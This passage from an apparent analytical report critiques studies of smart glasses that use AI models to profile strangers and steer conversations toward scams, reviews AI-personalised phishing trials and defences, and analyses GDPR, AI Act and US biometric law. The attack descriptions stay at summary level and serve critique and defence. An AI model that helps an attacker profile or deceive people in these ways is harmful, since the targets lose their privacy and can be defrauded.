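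A more serious problem is that Bi and colleagues report these answers only for the full system. They don't say how many people would take a call after an ordinary conversation, so the technology may have added little or nothing to the 85% reported with the full system. They compare only one outcome across all three conditions, how much people enjoyed the conversation, which 76.7% rated "very good" with the full system. That suggests the glasses make people more enjoyable to talk to, which would help a scammer, but it falls well short of showing that they make others easier to deceive.

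The claimed jump in trust has the same weakness. Bi and colleagues report that 26.7% of participants strongly trusted the other person before the conversation, giving 5 out of 5, and that 76.7% gave 4 or 5 afterwards. These thresholds differ, and since another 35% had been distrustful or sceptical beforehand, the share who gave 4 or 5 at the start could have been anywhere from 26.7% to 65%. Participants also reported their earlier trust only after the conversation, when they already knew whether they had enjoyed it. In the published questionnaire, the questions about trust before and after have the same wording, probably by mistake.

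The situation was also much safer than one a woman might face in a real café. The targets had agreed to let the researchers search their pages, and the attacker was another volunteer in the same approved study who would swap roles with them.

### PhySE and a defence from the same group

SEAR takes 43.3 seconds on average to produce a profile, which is a long delay in a face-to-face conversation. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhySE*, reduced this to 10.5 seconds by training an image model beforehand on pictures and descriptions of people, so that it can describe someone without a search. They also replaced SEAR's fixed stages with a program that uses the last few replies to select whether to keep chatting, appear more credible or ask for something.

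In PhySE, the attacker deliberately trains a generative model on personal data. The model is meant to memorise that data, whereas memorisation was an unwanted side effect in the extraction experiments. Because the attacker must already have collected the pictures, the model speeds up an attack on known targets but does little to identify strangers.

Participants rated conversation with PhySE only slightly higher than with SEAR, at 4.83 against 4.73 on a five-point scale. They gave an ordinary conversation 3.03. The gap between the two systems amounts to 50 people giving top marks instead of 46. PhySE also scored higher than SEAR on willingness to open links and take calls, but Yu and colleagues again give no figure for ordinary conversation.

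PhySE is probably not an independent confirmation of SEAR either. The two studies report the same number of participants, age range, average age and split between men and women, and almost identical ratings for the older systems. Removing either of PhySE's two parts lowered its rating to 3.00 or below, slightly worse than using no glasses, although a simpler combination of glasses and language model scored 4.13. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

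The group has since tested a defence that limits which faces the glasses may process, what the model can infer and what it may suggest. *UNSEEN* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that willingness to open links, add the attacker or answer calls fell from 85–93% to zero. That drop looks too large to come only from removing the attacker's advantage, which should have left an ordinary conversation. People rated ordinary conversations 3.03 in the PhySE study, but rated those with the defence on 1.12. The defence seems to have ruined the conversation, which would itself make people unwilling to take the attacker's calls. It also has to run on the attacker's own glasses or model, where a determined attacker could leave it out.

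### The chain from sensor to deception

The case against XR data depends on four conditions: a device collects personal data, a malicious person obtains it, that person can use it to profile a named individual, and the profile makes deception more likely to work. The evidence for ordinary personal data is quite different from the evidence for sensor data.

| Step | Ordinary personal data | Data from headset and glasses sensors |
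|---|---|---|
| Collection | Shown | Shown, in the makers' own privacy notices |
| Exposure to someone who might misuse it | Shown: public pages, and thefts such as Mercor's | Partly shown: contractors saw footage from glasses and players publish their movements, but there is no confirmed theft of gaze or movement data |
| Profile of a named person | Shown: accurate for 88% of volunteers in Heiding and colleagues | Partly shown: I-XRAY named people from a face, and movement identifies players within one game |
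| More successful deception | Partly shown: nearly double the clicks in Czybik and colleagues, with losses unmeasured | Untested |

Nobody has run the whole chain with XR data. The most important gap is in the last row, because the other steps would be much less alarming if the profile were useless to a fraudster.

In these experiments, the danger from generative AI also seems to come from attackers using the model as a researcher, writer or prompter. None of the attacks needed another company's model to leak anything. For about half of a university's staff, a fraudster with a list of email addresses can search the web instead of carrying out the first two steps.

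The other half, 3,731 people without public information, got only generic emails because there was nothing to personalise with, and they clicked at a rate of 36 per 1,000. Stolen data would make the biggest difference to this group. Someone who has kept her life off the internet but asks her smart glasses twenty questions a day still has a detailed profile, which an attacker could use after a single breach.

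### Would gaze, movement or emotion add anything?

No experiment has compared a message that uses a name, employer and interests with one that also uses gaze, movement or emotional data. SEAR comes closest because its glasses gave the model expressions and tone of voice. But every version that had these cues also had the profile from public pages, so the effect of the cues can't be separated from that of the profile.

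There are reasons to expect extended reality data to have only a small effect on personalised deception. In Czybik's trial, more information about a person did not lead to better phishing emails. In Francia's survey, the valuable details were about coworkers and projects, which a headset's motion sensors don't record. An attacker talking to someone face to face can already see whether that person is smiling.

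The argument for a larger effect depends on secrecy and timing. A fact that isn't online makes a phishing message more believable than one that is, because the target will wonder who else could know it. Someone who looked at the same pram three times on Tuesday might well open an email about it on Wednesday. But the shop's record of the items she opened would serve a scammer nearly as well as her gaze data, and her assistant's log would serve better than either. On present evidence, a company that wants to protect its users from fraud should worry about assistant logs first.

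A field trial could test whether gaze data makes phishing more effective, but it would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 10% to 12% at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, more than received AI-personalised emails in Czybik's whole trial. All of them would have to hand over gaze recordings first, which would put them on their guard. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field trial would have meant sending deceptive messages with real coworkers' names into real workplaces, and using gaze data would strengthen that objection.

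### What protects the target

The best evidence on training, the usual defence against phishing, is discouraging. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to one of four kinds of training or to none. Staff who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw either a training page or, in the untrained group, an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. How recently staff had completed the compulsory annual course made no difference to their failure rate.

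Part of the reason is that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The training is also shown only to people who click, a median of 10% per email, although more than 56% of staff clicked at least once over the eight months.

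Other studies report more encouraging results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees who fell for simulated phishing emails dropped from 8.5% to about 4.2% over a year of continuous training. The rate was lowest, at 2.8%, in August, when about a quarter of staff were on leave in any given week. Easier emails can also lower the rate over time, which is why Ho and colleagues insist on an untrained group for comparison. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 355 university members in which mindfulness-based training worked better than rule-based training or no training.

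Warnings cost less than training and may work about as well. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Lain and colleagues in which people who received training did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Czybik and colleagues cite another study in which people who had not been warned clicked more. In their own trial, however, about one in ten participants clicked on the personalised email even though all of them had been warned. That warning described phishing in general, and the researchers recommend that future warnings explain that a message full of correct personal details can be fake.

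Language models can also detect phishing. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues found that one model caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine emails, too many for everyday use, would still pass all 18 about 15% of the time.

All these methods depend on a person or a program noticing something wrong with the message, and a well-informed fake may have nothing wrong with it. Confirming a request through a second channel avoids that problem. If an email that appears to come from a colleague asks for a payment, the recipient can call the colleague on a number she already has. A parent can check a call in a daughter's voice the same way.

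None of these trials measured how much fraud this prevents, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Francia's survey does suggest people are willing to check. About half of those who would not open a link said they would investigate further, and several mentioned that a real request would have come by phone or workplace chat. How they investigate matters, because replying to the email or calling the number in it only reaches the attacker again.

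Checking through a second channel helps less against someone like SEAR's wearer, who claims to be a new acquaintance and has no known number to check. The woman at the subway station who went along with Ardayfio's story about a charity could have asked which event he meant or who had introduced them. His glasses might have shown him an answer, but he would have had to read it before replying.

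## European data protection law applied to smart glasses

Data protection law applies when a company collects a recording and decides what to do with it, whereas warnings, spam filters and calls to a known number help only after someone has personal details to exploit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

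If a tourist in Hamburg asks her smart glasses about a parking sign, the picture her assistant takes may also show a man at a nearby café table. The GDPR gives him rights even if he has never worn the glasses and has no Meta account.

### The man at the café table

The GDPR protects personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A picture of someone is personal data if somebody could recognise their face, even if Meta doesn't know their name. The EU's Court of Justice reads the definition broadly. It has accepted IP addresses and a candidate's exam answers as personal data, according to the law paper *Eye-tracking devices for virtual and augmented reality Metaverse environments*.

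Hamburg's data protection authority applied the definition to Ray-Ban Meta glasses in a 53-page report in September 2026. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the authority concluded that distinctive clothing, a name badge, or the wearer mentioning someone by name to the assistant can also identify a bystander. Blurring the man's face may therefore not be enough to take the picture outside the law.

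Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is processed. The tourist decides to photograph the street, but Meta decides to store the parking picture, show it to contractors and train on it.

The tourist may have no duties under the GDPR, which exempts people acting in a purely personal or household capacity. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, explained the limits of this exemption in its *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026. The exemption covers sending a picture to one friend and using the glasses for translation in a private setting. It does not cover posting the picture on a public account or wearing the glasses for work or politics.

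The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption for personal or household activities narrowly. In 2003 it refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about fellow parishioners on a web page. In 2014 it refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also covered the public street. The homeowner's case is closer to that of a tourist wearing smart glasses, since the homeowner had published nothing.

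Meta cannot use the exemption even when the tourist can. In an EDPB example close to the parking question, a company's AI answers the wearer by analysing an image from the glasses that includes other people. The company can be a controller in its own right, and it should not rely on wearers to meet its own duties, such as informing the people in the picture. That makes it hard for Meta to leave informing people to its customers, as the advice in Sunglass Hut's guide would.

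The Hamburg authority is stricter with the wearer. PPC Land reports that the authority compares a commuter who uses the assistant on a train to someone operating a body-worn camera. If Meta may train on the pictures, the authority considers the household exemption entirely lost, because the data then serves Meta's purposes as well as the wearer's. The wearer and Meta become joint controllers, and a person in the pictures could exercise their rights against either.

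This is consistent with the case law but hard on the tourist, who would owe an explanation to the people at every nearby table because she had not changed a default setting. The EDPB's emphasis on the companies seems more workable, since Meta chose the default.

The GDPR also requires a controller to have at least one of six legal bases for processing personal data. Only consent and legitimate interest could apply here, because the man has no contract with Meta, no law requires Meta to have his picture, nobody's life depends on it, and Meta performs no public task.

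Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company relying on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask for consent, but it must meet three conditions, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out in a consultation draft. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest (the balancing test).

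If Meta read the parking sign and deleted the picture at once, it would have a reasonable case on all three. But because glasses can record covertly, the Hamburg authority thinks the balance will favour the bystander in most everyday situations unless the wearer makes people aware. It sees a possible exception for blind wearers, who need the glasses to find their way and whom others can often recognise by a cane or a guide dog, but it wants each case judged separately.

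The man can also ask for a copy of his data or have it deleted, if he knows it exists. If Meta cannot tell which pictures show him, the GDPR lets it decline until he provides information that would help identify them, such as the time and the name of the café.

### When a face or a gaze gets extra protection

The GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This includes data about health or ethnic origin, and biometric data processed to uniquely identify a person. An ordinary photograph of someone therefore doesn't count as biometric data under this rule, but a faceprint that software makes from it to identify them does.

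Meta built and then removed a face recognition feature called Name Tag. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg investigators found database tables for faces and groups of faces in Meta's app, but the tables were all empty and the investigators could not confirm that recognition was running. They conclude that if it were, both Meta and the wearer would have to satisfy the stricter rules. Consent from the wearer's friends would not be enough, because the software would also make faceprints of bystanders.

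Gaze data shows how much depends on the word "purpose". Take one stream of readings from a headset's eye tracker and put it to four uses:

| Use of the same gaze data | Extra protection? |
|---|---|
| Selecting a button by looking at it | No |
| Checking that the wearer is the account's owner | Yes, as biometric data |
| Estimating whether the wearer has a neurological disorder | Yes, as health data |
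| Training a model to predict where people look | Probably not, if nobody tries to identify or diagnose anyone |

In the last case, it may still be possible to identify people from the data. Lohr and colleagues verified identity from 20 seconds of eye movement, and someone who later obtained the training set could try the same. The law's extra protection would apply only once they tried. The same gap exists for the Beat Saber movement recordings, because they were collected for a leaderboard rather than to identify players.

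The Court of Justice has ruled that the list of sensitive data should be read broadly, so gaze data that reveals illness should count as sensitive even if a company collected it to sharpen the display. *Eye-tracking devices for virtual and augmented reality Metaverse environments* argues that images of the eye are more dangerous than gaze directions, since the iris identifies a person whatever they are looking at, while inferences from gaze depend on what was on the screen. That argument supports the device makers' practice of deleting the images.

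Where the extra protection applies, consent must be explicit, which requires an express statement such as a completed form. Switching on eye tracking in a menu may not be enough. According to the paper, the headset makers' on-off settings are closer to the looser American idea of consent.

TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded research project, proposed deleting the purpose condition, so that biometric data would get the protection whatever a company wanted it for. This would cover the training set in the table's last row, but it would also require explicit consent for some uses that identify nobody. Makers would have to work out which streams of movement or gaze are distinctive enough to count as biometric data, which would be difficult because the cross-game results on movement are uneven.

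### What the recording light tells him

The duty to inform people filmed in public has become the central dispute. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on body cameras worn for a Swedish transport company (listed as C-422/24 in the Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria*, 2026). The court applied the rule for data collected directly from a person, which requires telling people the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, when they are recorded.

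When a company gets personal data indirectly, the GDPR exempts it from informing each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts that this exemption may cover web scraping. Meta would struggle to rely on it for smart glasses, because a camera pointed at someone collects that person's data directly.

Meta relies on a light on the frame to alert bystanders. The Hamburg investigators tested it on the first Ray-Ban Meta model and found it practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Only people who stood close and looked straight at the frame could see it, and it glowed dimly during conversations with the assistant. Certain stickers and paints hid the light from bystanders but let enough through to avoid triggering the sensor that detects covering. During video, the glasses checked for a cover only when recording began, so a wearer could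 cover the light a second later.

People also have to know what the light means. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid wants the glasses off the market, so a neutral survey would be better evidence, but the Hamburg tests support the same conclusion, and CNIL has also found the light insufficient because of its short range.

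If half of the people in a picture could see the light and 39% of those understood it, about one in five would know they were being recorded. These assumptions are generous for a sunny street, and they apply to pictures saved to the wearer's gallery. When second-generation glasses take the parking picture, the light stays off, so no one would know from it that they were being recorded.

The EDPB wants recording signals that work in varied lighting, possibly with a shutter sound, alerts to nearby phones, or frames that look less like ordinary glasses. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) reports that the EDPB's statement also warns that people could mistake a white light for a reflection. Phone alerts would reach only people who had signed up for them. Distinctive frames seem more promising, although the glasses sell partly because they don't look like cameras.

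Makers have some commercial reason to improve the recording signal. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses*, a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a survey in which 43% of Germans aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or would like to. In addition, 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them, and 82% thought a clearly visible signal important. Quite a few people who have used or want to use smart glasses must therefore also object to being recorded by them.

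### Can Meta train on his picture?

If a tourist's smart glasses take a picture to read a parking sign, using that picture to train a model is a second purpose. The EDPB says that companies must make sure any new processing is compatible with the original purpose. CNIL's compendium says the same about AI and adds that a company needs proper legal grounds for the new use.

The EDPB's statement considers two legal bases, consent and legitimate interest. SmarterArticles reports the Board's view that consent is difficult to get from people with whom the company has no relationship, and is not valid if given after the recording. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that legitimate interest remains possible in principle but would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. The Board's reason is that bystanders do not expect their data to be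 used for training, especially when they do not know they were recorded.

The Board describes its statement as preliminary. The statement is not a ban, binds no company and names no manufacturer. It also leaves room for answering the tourist's question, which the Board treats more leniently than commercial reuse.

The Hamburg authority is firmer, concluding that neither consent nor legitimate interest realistically covers training on bystanders' data. It also found that Meta's objection procedure for bystanders is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out and does not work retroactively.

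A court had already let Meta rely on legitimate interest once. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults. Meta started four days later, a year before the date that Sunglass Hut gives for the assistant on the glasses. The Hamburg authority argues that the two situations differ on nearly every fact that mattered to the court:

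| | Public post on Facebook | Man in the parking picture |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the data | The person, who made it public | Somebody else's glasses |
| Relationship with Meta | Registered user | None |
| Chance of knowing about the training | Information campaigns | Almost none |
| Chance to object beforehand | Yes | No realistic one |

The distinction is convincing and is probably the best guide to how a court would see the parking picture, though no court has yet decided the question. The authority also argues that the intrusion is potentially permanent because a model can retain training data and reproduce it. This argument is weaker, since the extraction experiments suggest that this is unlikely for one picture used once. The man's stronger complaint is that Meta kept his picture and let strangers look at it without his knowledge.

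In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether an AI model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. The EDPB (2024) answered that regulators must decide case by case. According to IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*, for a model to count as anonymous, it should be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data by querying it. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with documentation and the results of attacks on the model.

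If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR no longer applies to running it. If the model still holds personal data, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too, and a regulator can order the company to erase the data or, in a serious case, the model. The developer of a voice generator fine-tuned on 50 speakers would find anonymity hard to prove given the membership tests by Cai and colleagues. The developer of a large model that used the parking picture once would have a better chance of proving anonymity for that picture, but would have to prove it for everyone in the training set.

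If Meta unlawfully trained a model on a man's picture and the model retained no personal data about him, he could still complain about the storage of the picture and the training, but not about the model. The law may therefore leave him with little to recover.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause*, the Commission wanted to reduce compliance costs and the number of consent requests, and to state explicitly that legitimate interest can justify training AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. Soares reports that this position keeps the explicit reference to legitimate interest but drops the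 unconditional right to object that the Commission had included.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible, but the text doesn't mention AI | Stated explicitly | Stated explicitly |
| Objecting to the training | The person gives reasons, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds | Unconditional | As today |

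The GDPR gives people an unconditional right to object only to direct marketing. The Commission proposed extending this right to AI training in return for explicitly recognising legitimate interest as a legal basis for that training. The Council kept the legitimate interest provision, which helps developers, but dropped the extended right to object. Dropping the extension would not take away a right that people now have.

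Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, objects to this. Its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli told Soares that people would have to justify their objections while companies carried on training, "diminishing the users' control over their personal data". The argument is strong in the tourist's case, because she knows that Meta has her questions and might reasonably want them left out of training without explaining why.

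Neither version does much for the man at the café, because even an unconditional right to object is of no use to somebody who doesn't know there is anything to object to. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, described the first hurdle as "Do you know that you are filmed?" Theresia Crone, a law student and activist, said the next is that it is very hard to prove that a company used a particular recording for training.

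The argument for the change is that it would make the law more certain. Developers now have to rely on regulators' opinions and a few court rulings to know whether legitimate interest can cover training. An explicit rule would settle that question in every member state. But the Commission's text keeps the balancing test, which bystanders' footage fails under the Hamburg analysis. The risk that Meta could use smart glasses footage freely is therefore smaller than it sounds, unless courts take the new wording as a sign that the balance should usually favour training.

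The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), by contrast, has insisted that commercial innovation alone counts for little in the balancing of interests, and that a company must show that its use of personal data matches what people reasonably expect.

The industry association Bitkom argues that regulators should focus on what smart glasses do rather than on the product itself. It distinguishes devices that briefly process an image from those that store it, prefers better design and public information to a ban, and notes that phones, cars and household robots also have cameras. The distinction is useful, and it counts against Meta's default. Under it, a picture would be harmless if Meta discarded it after reading the sign, but not if Meta kept it for labelling.

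The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026, and the European Parliament also has to agree to the final text. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has acknowledged the need for safeguards but expressed confidence in the existing rules. The European consumer organisation BEUC asked her for stronger safeguards in a letter of 22 October, *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*.

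### Courts and regulators

Under the GDPR, the Irish data protection authority is Meta's lead regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Other national authorities can investigate and advise, but they usually have to go through the Irish authority to impose EU-wide measures on Meta. This may be one reason consumer and privacy groups have gone to court.

The most advanced case is in Amsterdam. Two organisations, Offlimits and The Firewall, demanded in the autumn that Meta withdraw the glasses from sale in the Netherlands. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) reports their argument that the glasses breach Dutch criminal law against photographing and filming people without consent. The consumers' association Consumentenbond joined them, and the court heard the claims on 26 November, according to *Meta could face Dutch ban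 on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta* describes two cases, which also target Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica.

According to Soares, the claimants want the court to halt sales, require changes to glasses that people already own, and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. She reports that the court expects to rule by 24 December 2026. It could ban sales because the glasses make secret filming too easy, without deciding whether Meta may train AI on the recordings. An order on training would matter more than a sales ban for data already on Meta's servers.

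On 19 November, a week before the hearing, the Dutch data protection authority advised consumers, after examining six models, not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. It also urged venue owners to ban them through house rules. The eyewear chain Hans Anders had already stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops in October.

Regulators' advice has shifted over the year. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* observed that Norwegian and French guidance in 2026 left most of the responsibility with the public, telling people to give warning before recording and to watch for other people's glasses. The EDPB's October statement put more responsibility on companies, and the Dutch authority now doubts whether people should buy smart glasses.

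Three legal actions in Germany rest on different laws. HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and seeks a sales ban on one model, which Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026) identifies as the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. German law restricts devices that disguise a camera or microphone as an everyday object, so the dispute may depend on whether sunglasses with a small light on the front count as such a disguise.

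The Federation of German Consumer Organisations accuses Meta of misleading advertising and has opened proceedings against it. According to Soares, the federation also sued Ray-Ban on 24 November for not warning customers that wearing the glasses in public could break privacy law. If the Hamburg authority is right about wearers' duties, the claim against Ray-Ban looks strong, because customers would want to know before buying the glasses that ordinary use could make them legally responsible for strangers' data.

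Hamburg's parliament has called for a ban on smart glasses in the city's public transport and swimming pools. The ban would protect people where they are most exposed, and staff could enforce it without knowing what Meta does with the pictures. Staff would still have to spot the glasses, which most people in HateAid's survey could not do with confidence.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned some uses, including inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not, for example, issue headsets that judge from workers' faces and eyes whether they are bored. The Act has also banned building face recognition databases since then by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is relevant to face search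 engines like the one I-XRAY relied on.

The Act also prohibits law enforcement from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. This prohibition would not cover a feature like Name Tag, but the feature would probably count as high-risk because it identifies people at a distance without their involvement. Its maker would then have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

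The AI Act also classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. A headset that only copies a smile onto an avatar is not covered, because the Act excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression. The system would be covered if the maker used the smile to infer that the wearer was enjoying an advertisement.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these high-risk duties. The Commission then proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emotion and face recognition. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that the EU's data protection bodies acknowledged objective reasons for a delay, such as the need for technical standards for companies to follow. The proposed postponement did not cover the separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them,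 which starts in August 2026.

The AI Act's duty to inform people falls on whoever uses the system, except those using it for personal, non-professional purposes. A shop whose staff wore glasses that infer customers' moods would have to inform the customers, but a man wearing the same glasses on a date would not have to inform the woman he was with. She would have to rely on the maker's duties under the GDPR and any national law on secret recording.

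## United States biometric privacy law applied to headsets and glasses

The man at the café table has far fewer rights if the tourist asks her parking question in Chicago instead of Hamburg. The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, which covers any data that relates to him. Texas, Illinois and Washington have standalone biometric laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). The Illinois and Texas laws protect only a short list of body measurements, so the man's rights in Chicago depend largely on whether somebody has measured his face.

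### The Illinois list

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) in 2008, when companies were trying out finger scanners in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators worried mainly that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

Before a company collects a biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release, which can be electronic. The company must destroy the identifier once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the identifier or otherwise profit from it, even with consent. Courts have read that ban narrowly, so it might not cover a company that trains a commercial model on faceprints.

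The Act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also covers information based on one of these that is used to identify someone. Data outside these two categories isn't covered, however well it identifies people.

| What the device records or the company makes from it | Does the Illinois law cover it? |
|---|---|
| Faceprint of a person in view | Yes |
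| Photograph of the same person | No |
| Iris scan that unlocks a headset | Yes |
| Voiceprint that recognises a speaker | Yes |
| Recording or transcript of a spoken question | No, unless somebody makes a voiceprint from it |
| Hand measurements from hand tracking | Disputable |
| Expressions from face tracking | Disputable |
| Gaze path | No |
| Head and hand movement | No |
| Muscle signals from a wristband | No |

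The Act also excludes physical descriptions such as height, which greatly helped the software in the Beat Saber study identify players. So none of the data the software used clearly falls under BIPA, whereas a faceprint would be covered even if it identified people far less accurately.

The law can cover a face scan made from a photograph, even though it excludes photographs themselves. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app to proceed (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*).

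Hand and face tracking are harder to classify. The software measures points on a hand or face, which sounds like a scan of its geometry, but makers can argue that the measurements don't identify anyone. Meta won with a similar argument in 2024 against Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account and complained that Facebook had turned friends' photographs of him into "face signatures". A federal appeals court accepted that BIPA protects people who don't use the service, but found that these signatures could not identify him. If Name Tag had deleted strangers' faceprints at once, Meta could have relied on that ruling. Storing strangers' pictures for later processing, as the removed code did, would have weakened that defence.

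A company can also argue that it never had the data. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users who had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The ruling helps Apple, which keeps the Vision Pro's eye measurements on the headset.

An exemption for health care may matter for glasses. In July, the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an eyewear company's online try-on tool because it wanted more evidence on whether the exemption applied (Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*). A company that scans faces to fit smart glasses with prescription lenses could try the same defence.

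BIPA is stricter than European law in that it applies to "any individual" as well as to companies, with no general exemption for household use. A wearer who made faceprints of strangers in a Chicago park could owe them damages.

### What a violation costs

Anyone whose rights under BIPA have been violated can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is higher. The company may also have to pay their legal fees.

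Suppose a virtual meeting app makes voiceprints of 10,000 Illinois users to label who is speaking, without a signed release. Each user joins two meetings a week for a year, and the app makes a new voiceprint each time. The company's maximum bill depends on how a court counts violations:

| How a court counts | Negligent | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Every voiceprint (104 per user) | $1.04 billion | $5.2 billion |
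| Once per user | $10 million | $50 million |
| Once per user for collecting, once for passing to a contractor | $20 million | $100 million |

The top row follows the Illinois Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the restaurant chain White Castle, which treated each scan as a separate violation. The legislature amended the Act in August 2024, and a person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method or repeatedly discloses it to one recipient. Scanning users' faces as well as their voices could still increase the damages, because a face and a voice are different identifiers.

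On 1 April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the amendment's limit on damages to cases already pending when the amendment passed (Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

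The limit seems reasonable, since measuring a user's voice 104 times does not cause 104 times as much harm as measuring it once. $10 million is still enough to make a small XR company ask users for signed consent.

### Texas, where only the state can sue

Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* lists the same identifiers as Illinois law. A company that captures one for a commercial purpose must inform the person and get consent, which need not be in writing. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The company behind the meeting app could therefore owe the state up to $250 million for its 10,000 users.

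In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition on Facebook, which affected "millions of Texans" according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Leads Nation*. If five million people were affected, the settlement would be $280 each, about a ninetieth of the maximum penalty for a single violation. Illinois users had already settled a class action over the same technology for $650 million, and those who filed claims received about $400 each.

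The Texas approach works better when people don't know they have been affected. The attorney general can demand documents before anyone has proof of harm, and did so with Meta's glasses in May 2026. National Law Review's *Texas AG Opens Investigation Into Meta Glasses* (2026) reports that the office is examining whether Meta misrepresents how it uses data, and is concerned about the plans for Name Tag. The office also objects that the recording light stays off in an "always enabled" mode. But Texans cannot sue under this law themselves, so they depend on the attorney general's priorities.

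Since 1 January 2026, Texas has also exempted much AI training from its biometric law. A company may process and store biometric identifiers to develop an AI system unless somebody uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. Under this law, a company could therefore scan Texans' faces without their consent to train a model that animates avatars, but it would need their consent for a product like Name Tag. If it later used the training scans for another commercial purpose, the law's storage and destruction rules and its penalties would apply.

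The exemption does not account well for the risk of deception. A voice generator can copy a woman's voice well enough to fool her mother without identifying anyone, so its developer could probably use the exemption. Under another Texas amendment, a picture on the internet does not by itself amount to consent unless the person in it made it public. Meta was considering having Name Tag recognise strangers with public Instagram accounts, and it could argue that they had made their pictures public themselves.

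### Muscle signals and neural data

Newer state laws protect neural data, roughly meaning measurements of the nervous system. Meta's muscle-reading wristband is the best test case for these laws in XR. A movement command travels from the brain through the spinal cord (the central nervous system), then along the nerves of the arm (part of the peripheral nervous system) to the muscle. The band picks up the signal at the end of that route, so whether a law covers it depends on how much of the route the law's definition of neural data includes.

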